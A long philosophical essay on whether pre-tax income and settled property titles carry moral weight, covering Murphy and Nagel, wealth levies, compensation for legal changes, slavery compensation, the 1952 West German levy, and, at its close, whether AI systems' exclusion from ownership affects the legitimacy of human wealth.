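Children claim toys as theirs well before they know anything about courts. In *Ownership reasoning in children across cultures*, Rochat, Robbins and colleagues (2014) tested 176 children aged three and five at seven sites, including a nursery in Shanghai, a village in Vanuatu, and the streets of Recife in Brazil, where a group of unschooled children lived. An experimenter acted out a quarrel between two dolls over an object, then asked the child whose it was, who should have it, and whether the child could give it to that doll.

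The children were most decisive when one of the dolls had made the object, though the researchers had expected children everywhere to favour the doll that had reached it first. Children in Shanghai often divided an object in half, but the children in Vanuatu and on the streets of Recife almost never did.

Li, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Chinese preschoolers' ownership reasoning based on first possession heuristic*, got a different result for finders. They told 120 children in Kunming, and later another 288, about a character who finds a shell on the beach and a second character who also wants it. Children from three to six mostly gave the shell to the finder. If the second character then made it into a whistle, five- and six-year-olds gave it to the maker, while three-year-olds still favoured the finder. No age group gave the shell to a character merely for playing with it. The children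 had to choose one character, whereas Rochat and colleagues also let children choose both or neither, which may account for some of the difference.

There are other ways to explain the older children's answers, though a follower of Locke might welcome them. Friedman, van de Vondervoort and colleagues argue in *First possession, history, and young children's ownership judgments* that children favour the first person they see with a toy because they are reasoning about its history. A child who sees a boy holding a ball may guess that he brought it with him, without believing that picking up a ball makes it his. Children also live among adults who have rules about property, even where the police are far away.

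Bertram (2013), in *Property in the Moral Life of Human Beings*, doubts that children simply copy the rules of ownership, because parents rarely teach them and often override children's claims to their toys. He thinks humans have a natural ability to use systems of ownership, much as we have a natural ability to learn languages whose words and grammar are conventional. Murphy and Nagel also compare property with language, but Bertram complains that they overlook this natural ability.

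### How much of the premise is left

If Murphy and Nagel meant that nobody could own anything without a state, the evidence is against them. Hobbes and Kant defended that claim by arguing that without a state, people could not trust others to respect their possessions or tell where one person's property ended and another's began. Bertram replies that a spear or a cow has clear enough edges for practical purposes, and that people in small societies can often trust one another enough.

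Unlike a spear, the worker's £742 is an entry in a bank's records, in a currency issued by a state, and it probably came from a company that exists because the law recognises it. A shareholder owns a claim on such a company. A patent holder owns a right to stop other people from making something, even if they invent it independently. Whalers could settle who owned a carcass because both crews could see the harpoon, but nobody can see who owns a patent. Bertram accepts that modern property involves legal conventions and that people sometimes have to settle ownership by law.

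The premise must therefore be narrowed from "no property without government" to "no modern market incomes without government". Hobbes's claim of equality must also be dropped, because a skilled whaling crew would have caught more than a clumsy one under any of Ellickson's rules. But this concession does little to help the worker, because she can't know whether she would have been among the more successful people without a state. Murphy and Nagel need only claim that she could not have had her present gross pay without one, which is very likely true.

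### Rights over the body

Even this modest premise may not support their conclusion. Holmes and Sunstein's point that rights cost public money also applies to the right not to be assaulted. A woman is safer because taxpayers fund police and courts, yet nobody concludes that she has only the rights over her body that the law gives her, or that Parliament could give one of her kidneys to a stranger without taking anything of hers. It is hard to see why needing the state's protection should cancel her claim to her pay if it does not cancel her claim to her kidney.

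David Gordon (2002), in *Property: Convention or Right?*, a review for the Mises Institute, draws a parallel with free speech. Suppose a government bans people from advocating libertarian property rights, and its defenders answer protests by saying that free speech is a legal category, so people have no liberty of speech beyond what the law grants them. Nobody would accept this reply, because we think people have a moral right to speak that legislators ought to respect.

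In *Misled by 'Property'* (2005), the legal philosopher J. E. Penner objects to the appeal to Hobbes for a similar reason. He compares it to using a nuclear weapon to remove one feature of a landscape. People could not safely enjoy any of their rights in a war of all against all, so if that showed that property rights depend on the state, it would show the same about every other right.

A conventionalist can reply that the state protects a woman's body but does not define it. Her arm would still be hers if the police disappeared, though she might have trouble defending it, whereas her £742 would not exist without banks, company law and a currency. *Mine Alone?* also concedes that strangers can see where her body ends without relying on a shared practice.

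This is a good reply, but it changes the argument. The cost of police and courts no longer matters, because a salary would still depend on legal rules if volunteers provided both for free. The reply also defends conventionalism better for some kinds of property than for others. A bicycle would still exist if the banks failed, and most people would still know whose it was, so the owner's claim to it resembles her claim to her arm more than her claim to a salary does.

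### Some taxes and any taxes

Gordon doubts that a market needs a government. He adds that even if it did, and the government had to collect taxes, this would justify only enough tax to pay for a limited state, and people could keep almost absolute rights to everything else.

Murphy and Nagel's argument does not show that the worker's tax bill of £140 is justified, let alone a higher one. They can accept this, since they leave open how much a legitimate system would take. Anyone who cites their argument to defend a particular tax rate still has the harder task of justifying that rate.

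But Gordon's alternative does not restore a pre-tax baseline either. Suppose a minimal state costs £100 a week and has two taxpayers, who earn £200 and £800. It could raise the money in several ways.

| Who pays for the minimal state | The person on £200 keeps | The person on £800 keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Each pays £50 | £150 | £750 |
| Each pays 10 per cent | £180 | £720 |
| Each pays 20 per cent of income above £300 | £200 | £700 |

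All three taxes would pay for the same courts and police. The first taxpayer cannot know from her gross pay alone whether she is entitled to £150, £180 or £200. Somebody must first decide how to share the cost. There is also no reason to think the two taxpayers would still earn £200 and £800 under a minimal state. Without public schools or state-funded research, they might have different jobs or none.

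Gordon suggests that people could pay for a limited government through voluntary contributions. This would remove the need for taxes, and with it the second step of Murphy and Nagel's argument. But people would get the same police protection whether or not they contributed, so many might let others pay.

### What labour is worth

The legal philosopher Andrei Marmor, in *On the Right to Private Property and Entitlement to One's Income*, agrees that nobody has a right to her pre-tax income, but he thinks this is true whether property is natural or conventional. He accepts that people have a right to the fruits of their labour, but argues that we cannot work out what those fruits are without a system of norms for things like fair bargaining and pricing.

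Suppose a nurse could earn £30 an hour in a city where several hospitals compete for staff, but only £22 in a town with one hospital. She works equally hard in both places and helps her patients just as much. Competition law, strike rules and the number of nurses the state licenses could also change her wage. None of these wages is what her work is worth apart from any rules. Marmor concludes that she can have a right only to a fair assessment of the value she adds, which depends on the norms of her society.

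Unlike the reply about the body and the bank balance, Marmor's argument would work even if people had natural rights to land and tools. It also explains why someone who grows carrots on her own plot seems to have a better claim to what she produces than the nurse does. We can see the carrots, but we can only measure the nurse's contribution by comparing it with everyone else's.

But Marmor is too quick to say that the nature of property is irrelevant. A follower of Nozick does not have to claim that the worker's labour was worth £742. He can say that the employer owned the money and chose to give it to her, as an aunt might for her birthday. If natural property rights extended to the employer's bank balance, this would be a serious objection, and Marmor's point about measuring labour would not answer it. Marmor's argument can defeat the claim that she earned the whole £742, but conventionalists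 still need to answer the claim that its owner gave it to her.

Marmor also recognizes a stronger claim for the worker than some readers of Murphy and Nagel would. If she has a right to a fair assessment of her work, an employer may violate it by taking advantage of her lack of other job offers. A government could also violate it by setting taxes that leave people almost nothing for difficult and useful work.

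### Owning money and owing tax

Penner thinks both sides are wrong to treat taxation as a question about property. A state that expropriates a field to build a road wants that particular field, but when it taxes the owner, it usually doesn't matter which of her coins or bank accounts the value comes from. Penner thinks even feudal lords who received grain and services were collecting value in the only form available. Their tenants began paying in money once it was in common use.

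So the worker might own her £742 and still owe £140 of it in tax, just as she might owe £300 of it in rent. Nobody thinks that a landlord confiscates his tenant's property by collecting the rent. If she objects to the tax, she has to show that she does not owe the money, and it is not enough to say that it was hers. Penner therefore thinks that justifications for property rights have little bearing on whether a tax is just. On this view, Murphy and Nagel could have skipped their attack on ownership and pointed out that property is not the only thing that matters.

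The philosopher Leif Wenar objected to Penner that a thing and its value can be morally equivalent. If Jane points a gun at Joe and demands his gold bar, she wrongs him just as much as if she demands the £50,000 it is worth. Penner accepted that different demands can be alike in some moral respects but maintained that taxation and expropriation raise different concerns.

Wenar's example shows that a demand for value needs a justification too. The tenant owes rent because she agreed to pay it, but most taxpayers never agreed to a tax, so Penner has to explain why they owe it. He assumes that people can have obligations to the state, and anyone who rejects this assumption will think the tax collector is more like Jane than like the landlord.

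Accepting Penner's proposal also means giving up the claim that pre-tax income has no moral standing. If the worker owned the money before she paid the tax, the state must at least explain why she owed the tax.

### Hume against Murphy and Nagel

The economist Anthony de Jasay, in *Property and its Enemies. Part II. Is Ownership a Myth?*, accuses Murphy and Nagel of misunderstanding the word "convention". Hume held that the rules of stable possession, transfer by consent and promise-keeping were conventions that existed before government and needed no legislator. De Jasay says legislation differs because the winners of a political contest impose it on the losers. He therefore finds the phrase "legal convention" confused. In his view, calling property a legal convention is trivially true if it means only that owners keep what the tax laws leave them. If it means more, he thinks Murphy and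 Nagel must be imagining society as a single mind that chooses for everybody.

This criticism is partly about words. Even if we say "legal rule" instead of "legal convention", an employer who holds a drug patent can still pay more because of a law that could have been different. It may be trivial that people legally keep what is left after tax, but it is not trivial that they have no prior moral claim to the money taken in tax.

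De Jasay also makes a positive case. Suppose a farmer has a sack of grain, promises it to a labourer for a day's work, and hands it over. Under Hume's three rules, the grain is then the labourer's, even before any government has made a law. De Jasay thinks people own everything they acquire through free transactions in the same way. He accepts that there might be reasons for redistribution, though he has found none, but he insists that acting on them would override justice.

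The grain case is convincing. But custom alone did not give the worker's employer £742 to hand over, and the employer promised her that sum under laws that required it to deduct £140. De Jasay also cannot easily rely on Hume, who would have opened private granaries in a famine.

A better version of the criticism appears in *Property Rights are Conventional, So Libertarianism Is False?*, a reply to the philosopher Philip Pettit on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians. The post accepts that property is conventional but denies that this allows the state to redistribute it. Custom can produce law without a legislature, and customary rights might prevent a state from interfering with what people hold.

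If a naval captain had cut a whale loose from the boat holding it and sold the carcass, for example, the whalers could have complained that he took what was theirs, even if no statute mentioned whales. Murphy and Nagel therefore can't infer from "property is conventional" that the state may distribute it as it likes. They must add that the conventions which gave the worker her salary include tax law, and that legislators have the authority to change those conventions. Both claims are plausible for a salary in a democracy, but less so for a fishing village whose customs are older than the state that now governs it.

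### A state without limits

Maultzsch argues that Murphy and Nagel's concept of property leads to a purely consequentialist state, which considers only outcomes and need not respect anyone's moral rights. Gordon says that their concept would make everyone a slave of the government.

Murphy and Nagel expected readers to object that their view gave the government "the entire social product" and made take-home pay a kind of dole. But if nobody owns pre-tax income before there are rules about it, the government does not own it either. A minister who claimed that income for the government would be making the same mistake as a taxpayer who claimed all of her gross pay for herself.

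Gordon thinks Murphy and Nagel contradict themselves. They sympathise with the Hegelian idea that people need some private property to express their personalities. If so, he says, there must be some property that a government cannot morally tax away, and they have conceded that the power to tax has moral limits. They have, but the concession is consistent with their view. Any just system has to respect a right to enough property to live one's own life, but two just systems could do so while giving the same person different gross pay.

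Gordon's best example is a tax on what people could earn. Suppose an executive gives up a salary of several million dollars to become a Trappist monk, and the government goes on taxing him as if he still received it. Murphy and Nagel reject such a tax as too radical an interference with people's autonomy. Gordon replies that they can't object that it forces people to work, because this would bring them close to Nozick's comparison of income tax with forced labour.

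However, a right to pre-tax income would not explain very well what is wrong with the monk's tax, since he has no income. The tax is wrong because he would have to leave the monastery to pay it. An income tax lets him stay, and the worker can choose a less well-paid job and pay less. Murphy and Nagel can therefore treat interference with people's choice of work as a matter of degree, though they cannot say exactly where it becomes too much. This still limits taxes, though it will not satisfy people who want a fixed limit.

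Maultzsch's charge is more serious if the only test of a system is its total effect on welfare. A government could then justify ruining one person whenever this produced enough small gains for others. The legal scholar Edward McCaffery suggested to Penner that Murphy and Nagel's argument was utilitarian, though Penner doubted it. But conventionalists don't have to be utilitarians. They can require that a system be justifiable to each person who lives under it, including the one it treats worst, and they can recognise rights over bodies, speech and religion that no property rule may override.

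Maultzsch asks whether the state should bear a burden of proof before it taxes, though he does not treat market outcomes as sacred. Murphy and Nagel could accept that the state must justify its taxes to the people who live under them. They would add that it must also justify low taxes to someone who can't afford a home, and that it can't do so just by pointing out that other people have higher pre-tax incomes.

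### The argument that survives

Murphy and Nagel's argument is most defensible when it leaves out the war of all against all and does not assume that people lose a claim because taxpayers fund its protection.

1. The size of a modern wage depends on many rules, including company, patent, employment and tax law.
2. Several different sets of these rules could be just, and the same worker would have different gross pay under each.
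3. She has no prior claim to the particular set of rules that gives her £742.
4. So the fact that her gross pay is £742 does not show that a tax of £140 takes something she already owned.

Critics will mostly attack the third step. Somebody who believes that natural rights extend to bank balances will reject it. To answer her, conventionalists have to argue, as *Mine Alone?* does, that nobody can acquire that much authority over strangers without a shared practice, and that the practices which make a salary possible include taxes. Repeating that banks need governments is not enough. Whoever is right about property, Marmor's argument gives conventionalists a second reason to deny that the worker earned exactly £742.

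The argument is strongest for patents, shares and salaries, because we can hardly describe them without mentioning the law. It is weaker for vegetables someone grew or a fish she caught, and it does not threaten her rights over her own body. Most houses fall in between. People could live in their homes and recognise one another's without a land registry, but mortgages, leases and market prices depend on rules much as salaries do.

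The worker cannot object to the £140 merely by pointing to the gross pay on her payslip, because the rules under which she earned that pay also required the tax. But if Parliament decided next year to collect another £140 from wages she had already received and spent, she could object that she had relied on those rules, and her objection would not assume that she owned her pre-tax income.

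## When changing the rules takes what people own

Suppose the worker puts £50 of her £602 into a savings account every week for twenty years. She ends up with £52,000 before interest. Murphy and Nagel deny that she ever owned the £140 a week that went in tax, but their argument gives no reason to deny that she owns the £52,000. She paid the tax the law required, and the law assigned the rest to her. If Parliament now takes half of her savings, she can object without appealing to natural rights or her gross pay.

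Legislators can take what people own by changing the rules, even though property is a legal convention. Murphy and Nagel are right that a savings account has no more standing outside the law than a wage has. But the law has already settled who owns the savings, which it has not done for gross pay, so seizing them needs a justification beyond the fact that property is conventional.

A conventionalist might reply that the convention includes Parliament's power to change it. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so in Hohfeld's terms the worker has no legal immunity against losing her savings by statute. Perhaps she always owned them subject to that power. But Parliament could also pass an Act giving one named woman's house to her neighbour, and the woman would surely have a complaint. An Act determines what people legally own afterwards, but legislators may still have wronged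 someone by passing it.

### Taxation and confiscation

Wendt distinguishes a standing tax from a one-off confiscation. Under a standing income tax, nobody receives untaxed wages, but a confiscation takes away property that the rules had treated as securely the owner's. He therefore holds that confiscation infringes the owner's moral entitlement, even if that entitlement rests only on earlier conventions. A government may be justified in taking a field for a railway if it pays the owner, but the taking is still an infringement that needs justification.

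This seems right for the wage and the field. A yearly tax on wealth is harder to classify, because it is a standing rule that applies to things people already own.

Suppose a retired shopkeeper has £1,000,000 in investments that only keep pace with inflation, and she spends none of it. If the government taxes wealth at 2 per cent a year, after twenty years she has £1,000,000 × 0.98²⁰, or about £668,000. If it instead takes a single levy of 33 per cent today, she has £670,000, so the levy leaves her slightly better off. If her investments grow by 3 per cent a year after inflation, the levy still leaves her slightly better off, with about £1,210,000 after twenty years rather than £1,206,000 under the yearly tax.

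Anyone who calls the levy a confiscation and the yearly tax an ordinary rule must therefore point to something other than the amount. Austin (2014) uses the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's eight principles of legality to explain how judges have shaped property law. The principles include that rules should be general, public and stable, and should not apply to the past. Austin connects them with two purposes of law, letting people plan and stopping officials from using power arbitrarily. A yearly tax usually serves both purposes better than a levy.

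The shopkeeper can adjust to a yearly tax. If she spends £500,000 in the first week, the tax takes only about £166,000 from the rest over twenty years. A levy on what she owned last month takes £330,000 whatever she does now. She can also campaign for the yearly tax to be repealed. If a new government abolishes it after five years, she has lost about £96,000. A new government could reverse the levy only by giving the money back.

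The yearly tax is also more general than a one-off levy. A levy on everyone with more than £500,000 this April applies to no one by name, but a man who sells his company in May escapes it. Ministers planning a one-off levy can choose the date and the threshold knowing almost exactly who will pay. They cannot know who will be paying a permanent tax in twenty years, and those people may include their own children.

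Advance notice of a tax helps owners less than it seems to. Suppose a building brings in £30,000 a year in rent, and investors want a return of 3 per cent, so it sells for £1,000,000. Parliament announces a permanent tax of £10,000 a year on the building, and the landlord can't raise the rent to cover it. A buyer would now receive only £20,000 a year after tax, and so would pay only about £667,000. The landlord loses a third of the building's value on the day of the announcement, and she can't avoid the loss by selling. The buyer will pay the tax every year but lose nothing by it, because the purchase price was lower.

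This tax fits Wendt's description of taxation because it is a standing rule that applies to every later owner. Yet its whole cost falls on the person who held the building on one particular day, as the cost of a levy would. The form of a measure is therefore a poor guide to whether it takes people's property when they own long-lasting things they cannot move or use up. A landlord who faces such a tax has much the same complaint as the shopkeeper who faces the levy, and a conventionalist has to answer both.

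### Legitimate expectations

Bentham thought losing a thing is worse than never having had it. An owner makes plans around what she has, and it can come to feel like part of her. So someone who thinks property is created entirely by law can still consider taking people's savings worse than taxing next year's wages to raise the same sum.

Bentham thought a measure could do harm even if it took the form of a general rule. He argued that if a legislator forces interest rates down by a fifth, lenders are in the same position as if robbers took a fifth of their fortune every year. He also asked why a legislator who found it good to take one fifth would not take another. He demanded complete compensation for officials whose posts a government abolishes. Each taxpayer gains too little from the saving to notice, while the official may lose everything he lives on.

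Much of Bentham's practical advice was about timing. He wrote that a law that goes against what people expect should begin "at a distant period", so that the present generation notices no change and the next grows up prepared for it. He thought the rulers who dissolved the monasteries should instead have banned new members and let the orders die out, so that no monk lost his home. He also thought legislators could redistribute most easily when somebody died without close family, because nobody would yet be counting on the money.

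The advice suits monasteries better than buildings that people buy and sell, because delaying a tax on such a building reduces the current owner's loss but doesn't eliminate it. If the £10,000 tax on the landlord's building starts in twenty years instead of now, the building's price still falls immediately, by about £185,000 instead of £333,000. Even with a sixty-year delay, she loses about £57,000.

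A greater difficulty is that Bentham treated expectations as facts about people's minds. As Harris observes, this led him to leave almost any distribution largely in place, a conclusion modern libertarians reach from quite different premises. But a burglar may expect to keep what he stole, and his disappointment at losing it is no reason to let him keep it. We therefore need some way to tell which expectations deserve protection.

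In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls argued that people who act on the public rules of just institutions become entitled to what those rules assign them. On his account, they need not deserve it in any deeper sense, and they could not have claimed it before the institutions existed, but once they have done their part, it would be unjust to withhold it. This fits conventionalism well, because the worker has a real claim to her £52,000 even though it depends on rules that people made.

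Rawls's account gives much less guidance about people who live under unjust rules, as nearly everyone probably does. If only just institutions could create legitimate expectations, a cleaner who had saved for a decade under an unfair tax system would have no better claim to her money than a profiteer has to his. If any settled rule could create them, slaveholders had legitimate expectations too. More plausibly, the more unjust a rule is, the weaker the expectations it creates. Suppose £300,000 of the landlord's £1,000,000 comes from a law that unjustly stops other people from building homes nearby. Her claim to that £300,000 is weaker than her claim to the rest. She might still ask for time to repay a mortgage she took out when the building was worth more.

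Whether an expectation is legitimate also depends on what the person expected. British governments change tax rates so often that a saver who counted on forty years of unchanged rates was relying on her own guess, not on the law. But she could reasonably expect not to lose half her account overnight. Legitimate expectations therefore protect her much better against sudden and selective losses than against a gradual rise in general taxes.

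People who aren't owners also make plans that rely on existing property law. Austin discusses *Moore v. Regents of University of California*, where the judges hesitated to recognise property in bodily tissue, partly because medical researchers had long assumed that nobody owned it. Creating a new property right would have upset the researchers' plans, just as abolishing an existing right upsets its owner's. If lawmakers protected everybody who had relied on existing law, Fuller warned, "the whole body of our law would be ossified forever". Some people's plans have to be upset, and legislators must decide who should bear the losses.

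### Michelman's test for compensation

American courts had trouble deciding when the government should pay for such losses. The law professor Frank Michelman (1967), in *Property, Utility, and Fairness*, noted that the government had to compensate a landowner if it flew military jets low over her land, but that courts had held it owed her nothing if the jets did the same harm from just outside her boundary. The government would very likely pay for taking a foot or two of frontage she never used, but it might pay nothing for diverting the traffic her shop depended on.

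Michelman proposed comparing three quantities. The efficiency gain is what the winners from a project would pay to have it, minus what the losers would demand for agreeing to it. Demoralisation costs include the distress that losers and their sympathisers feel on learning that the losers will not be compensated, and the work and investment that people give up because they fear the same treatment. Settlement costs are the time, effort and resources needed to settle everybody's claims, excluding the compensation itself, which only moves money from one person to another.

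Suppose a new road would bring an efficiency gain of £10 million. What the government should do then depends on the other two costs.

| Demoralisation costs | Settlement costs | Best course on Michelman's utilitarian test |
|---|---|---|
| £4 million | £1 million | Build the road and compensate |
| £4 million | £6 million | Build the road without compensating |
| £12 million | £15 million | Do not build the road |

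Nobody can measure demoralisation this precisely, and Michelman did not think officials could find out by asking people how demoralised they expected to be, so he looked for signs instead. The case for compensation is stronger if one person's loss is unusually heavy and easy to value, or if it is doubtful that the project is worthwhile. It is weaker if many people bear similar losses, if those who lose also benefit, or if they had enough influence to win some other concession.

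The test assumes that losses people inflict on purpose are more discouraging than accidents. Michelman defended this on the grounds that people can insure against random misfortune and then stop thinking about it, whereas a majority can choose its victims and return to the same ones, so people who fear it will spend their energy defending themselves. He admitted he did not know whether this was psychologically accurate, but he thought anyone who justified the existing practice by its effects on production had to assume something like it.

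He also offered a test of fairness, based on Rawls's early papers. Refusing compensation is fair if the loser ought to be able to see that consistently refusing it in such cases exposes people like her to less risk in the long run than consistently paying it would. If the government paid everyone, some useful projects would be too expensive to carry out and she would miss her share of their benefits, but if it paid nobody, she might one day have to bear a ruinous loss alone.

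The two tests usually agree, but not always. In an example from Michelman, conservation officials ban travel across a wilderness, first by air and then by land, and the owner of a small hunting camp has to close it because nobody can reach it. Fairness clearly requires compensation, but a utilitarian official might refuse to pay, calculating that hardly anyone will hear of the case and be demoralised by it.

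Michelman's tests are easiest to apply to roads and airports, where somebody's loss is a side effect, whereas a wealth levy is meant to take money from the people who pay it. If the government took £330,000 from the shopkeeper and then paid her £330,000 in compensation, the levy would raise nothing. Michelman accepted that there is little more to say about compensation if paying it would defeat the only purpose that could justify a measure. His tests therefore cannot show that she should get her money back, but they do give legislators a reason to avoid levies that would make other people afraid to save.

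### Kaplow's argument against relief

Many economists are less sympathetic to people who lose when the law changes. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, Kaplow (1986) argued that uncertainty about what governments will do is in many respects like other uncertainty. Governments normally leave investors to cope with falling demand or a rival's invention, and he thought they should usually do the same when laws change.

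Relief can do harm by encouraging wasteful investment. Suppose a firm is considering building a factory for £100 million. The factory will earn £130 million unless Parliament bans its product as dangerous, in which case it will earn nothing. The chance of a ban is 40 per cent. Without compensation, the firm would earn £78 million on average, so it does not build. If the government promises to refund the £100 million in the event of a ban, the average rises to £118 million and the firm builds. It profits on average only because taxpayers cover the loss, and the country spends £100 million on a factory worth £78 million on average.

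Besides paying full compensation or none, governments can delay a reform, introduce part of it, exempt existing investments (grandfathering), or tax the people who gain (Kaplow 2003, *Transition Policy*). *Retroactivity in Law & Economics*, a debate paper, argues that supporters of relief tend to forget the last option and want to cushion taxpayers' losses while letting them keep their windfalls. It also concedes that no general rule for or against relief can be right every time.

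Shavell (2008) gives a reason to keep rules more stable that does not depend on sympathy for people who lose from a change. A new rule may bring smaller benefits when people have already complied with an old one. Suppose a factory has spent £5 million on filters that remove most of its smoke, and slightly better filters would cost another £6 million. A regulator might sensibly require the better filters in new factories, which have to buy filters anyway, and let the old factory keep what it has.

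Economists have also applied the insurance argument to confiscation. American courts require the government to pay the owner of seized land "a full and exact equivalent" of its value. According to *Uncompensated Takings*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, prominent scholars have argued in recent decades that the government should pay nothing and let owners buy insurance. Owners would then have less reason to put up expensive buildings on land the state is likely to need, and the state would save on administration.

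This argument works much better for factories than for savings. The firm knew that its product might be dangerous, and the risk of a ban gave it a good reason not to build. If the worker had known that the government might seize her savings, she would have had a reason not to save, which helps nobody. Insurance also cannot protect all owners against a levy on all large fortunes, because the insurers would have to recover the cost from the owners. And even if everyone could insure cheaply against a loss, whoever caused it might still wrong them, just as a burglar wrongs a homeowner who has insurance.

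### Compensating slave owners

Britain's abolition of slavery is a hard case for anyone who thinks that ending a legal title always takes something from its holder. Parliament passed the abolition Act on 28 August 1833. According to *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43* (2022), a Bank of England paper, the Act emancipated more than 800,000 enslaved people and set aside £20 million for their owners (about £1,958 million in August 2022 prices), or a little under £25 for each person freed. The owners could also make the people they had enslaved work unpaid as "apprentices" for up to six more years.

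According to Tax Justice Network (2020), a campaign group, the £20 million was 40 per cent of the Treasury's annual income, and the people who had been enslaved received nothing. Historians at University College London documented awards to 46,000 slave owners, according to a submission to REF, Britain's national assessment of university research. Shepherd and Reid report from the same research that half of the money stayed in Britain and went to about 3,000 people. That is an average of over £3,300 each. The government borrowed to pay the slave owners, and according to the Treasury, taxpayers finished paying off the debt only in 2015. Shepherd and Reid point out that those taxpayers included descendants of the enslaved.

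The slave owners had legal title, and many had paid the market price under laws that Parliament had long upheld. On Bentham's view of expectations, they had a claim to compensation. A discussion of John Stuart Mill's work published by Liberty Fund (2015) attributes to him the similar view that moving away from even an immoral status quo requires compensation, for the abolition of slavery as much as for less radical reforms.

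However, Wendt is surely right that slavery gave slaveholders no moral entitlements. If so, Parliament took nothing to which they had a moral claim when it ended their legal titles, and it owed them no compensation. Some bystanders had a better case for help, such as an elderly widow whose only income came from a plantation she had never seen. But she could have claimed only relief from poverty, not the market price of human beings. The enslaved had much stronger claims on the same £20 million, for years of forced labour and everything else the law had allowed owners to do to them.

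The payment may still have been right if Parliament could not have passed the Act without it. The Bank of England paper describes the payment as part of the compromise that helped secure abolition. Paying people to stop a grave wrong can be better than letting it continue, as when a family pays a ransom, but it does not imply that the recipients had a right to the money. Compensation is therefore poor evidence that a government took something that morally belonged to the people it paid.

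The case also exposes a danger in Michelman's utilitarian test. The owners were wealthy and well connected, so their demoralisation would have counted heavily, while officials could easily have overlooked the despair of people who had no vote and owned nothing. Michelman did add that not all expectations are justified, and the test needs that restriction. Without it, legislators would have to compensate whoever could complain most effectively.

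### The West German levy of 1952

The slave owners should never have had the titles they lost, but the titles West Germany reduced were mostly unobjectionable. Allied bombing had destroyed millions of homes in the Second World War, and millions of Germans had fled or been driven from the east with little more than they could carry. The currency reform of June 1948 then wiped out most cash savings. Other people still had their houses, farms and factories, often through luck.

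In 1952 the West German parliament passed a law for the *Lastenausgleich* (equalisation of burdens), which imposed a levy of 50 per cent on the net wealth people had held on 21 June 1948, with allowances for small fortunes. The proceeds went to help those who had lost their property. Payers could spread the levy over about thirty years, until 1979. Leaving interest aside, someone with 200,000 marks above the allowance owed 100,000 marks, or about 3,333 marks a year. If her property earned 5 per cent a year, she received 10,000 marks and could pay the levy without selling anything.

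The levy had features of both a tax and a confiscation. It was based on wealth held four years earlier, so nobody could reduce it by spending or giving money away, and anyone who became rich after 1948 paid nothing on the new fortune. In these respects it was like the shopkeeper's 33 per cent levy, and it took a larger share. But the instalments came to about 1.7 per cent of the payer's original wealth a year, close to the shopkeeper's yearly tax, and the payer had decades to plan for them.

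Anyone who thinks that every reduction of a settled title is a violation must condemn this law. That is hard to accept, because the factory owner had done no more to deserve keeping her factory than a refugee had done to deserve losing his farm. It seems more honest to say that the levy infringed her entitlement, and that the government had good reasons for this, than to say that it took nothing of hers. Property in a country that had just lost a war may always have been subject to such claims, but the law in force in 1948 had recognised her as owner of the whole factory.

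This answer creates a problem for Wendt, who holds that even permissible infringements of property require compensation, because compensating the factory owner in full would have undone the levy. He could reply that she received something in return, since the country avoided a permanent class of destitute refugees and she could have relied on the same help if her factory had been bombed. This is the long-run fairness that Michelman looked for, though these benefits may not have been worth half of her wealth. If this reply fails, Wendt has to admit that a community may sometimes spread the losses from a disaster without compensating those who pay.

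### Changes that need a further argument

Conventionalists can easily defend changes that apply to future gains. If Parliament raises next year's income tax, shortens the term of patents that nobody has applied for yet, or taxes future lottery prizes, nobody loses title to anything. The same is true of an inheritance tax that starts late enough for families to plan, because the heirs may be disappointed but do not yet own what they hoped to inherit.

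Ending a title is also easy to defend if the title was a serious wrong to somebody else. Slavery is the clearest case. Parliament likewise had no reason to think it was robbing husbands when it let married women keep their own property. It is much harder to decide what to do about a title that is only somewhat unjust, such as one whose value depends partly on bad planning laws. The owner may have paid full price for it, and the person who profited most from the injustice may have sold it years ago.

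Conventionalism does much less to justify a government in cancelling its debts, reducing pensions that people have already earned, or seizing the savings of an unpopular group, because the holders have titles under the very conventions that conventionalists say create property. A government might be able to justify such measures in an emergency, but it would need more than the fact that property is a convention. It would have to show that the need was real, that it was not singling out these people because they were weak or disliked, and that it could not have raised the money more fairly.

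A wealth tax lies between these groups, and whether it needs a special defence depends on its details. At half a per cent a year, with several years' notice, it might cost a saver less than an ordinary bad year on the stock market. At 20 per cent a year, it would leave the shopkeeper with about £328,000 after five years, and she could fairly call it confiscation.

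## Whether human wealth is legitimately held if AI systems cannot own

The shopkeeper can complain of confiscation only if the £1,000,000 was legitimately hers. Similarly, anyone who wants to keep human wealth from digital minds has to assume that humans legitimately hold nearly everything they own. Followers of Nozick test that assumption by asking how people came to hold their wealth. Conventionalists ask whether the property system under which people got it is a good one. Any such system includes a rule about who can own things, and the current rule excludes AI systems.

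### Broken chains of title

Wendt objected to Nozick that almost nothing people own today has a history free of injustice. Suppose a nobleman's soldiers drove the villagers out of a valley in 1650, and nine buyers have since paid a fair price for the land, the last of them paying £1,000,000. The nobleman had no title to sell, so on Nozick's theory none of the buyers got one, however honest they were. On the same theory, the present owner has no title to any rent she has saved from the valley.

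Nozick's principle of rectification requires us to estimate what would have happened without the injustice and move holdings towards that. Nobody could do this for the valley. The villagers might have sold the land in 1700, and many of their descendants would never have been born if the families had stayed. Nozick saw the difficulty and suggested that a society might use a rough rule instead. If the worst-off people are the most likely to descend from victims of injustice, the society could make the worst-off group as well off as possible. He thought past wrongs might be serious enough to require a larger state for a while. People who cite Nozick against present taxes often leave out his statement that nobody could use his theory to condemn a particular scheme of transfer payments unless rectification clearly could not justify it.

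But rectification does little for digital minds, because the soldiers took the valley from the villagers, and if anyone should get it back, the villagers' descendants should. English judges took a similar view of defective titles in *Armory v Delamirie* (1722). A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and would not return them. The court held that the boy did not own the jewel but could keep it against everyone except the owner. The woman who bought the valley is in much the same position. She does not own the land by Nozick's standard, but that gives a digital mind no right to it, just as the boy's lack of ownership gave the goldsmith no right to the stones.

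The Lockean proviso might help digital minds more. Locke's version requires takers to leave enough for others. If digital minds count among those others, they would have the same grievance as any other latecomer, because they would arrive after people had taken all the land. Under Nozick's weaker version, they would have a grievance only if they were worse off than if everything had stayed open to all. That would be hard to show for a mind running on chips that nobody would have made without secure ownership of factories.

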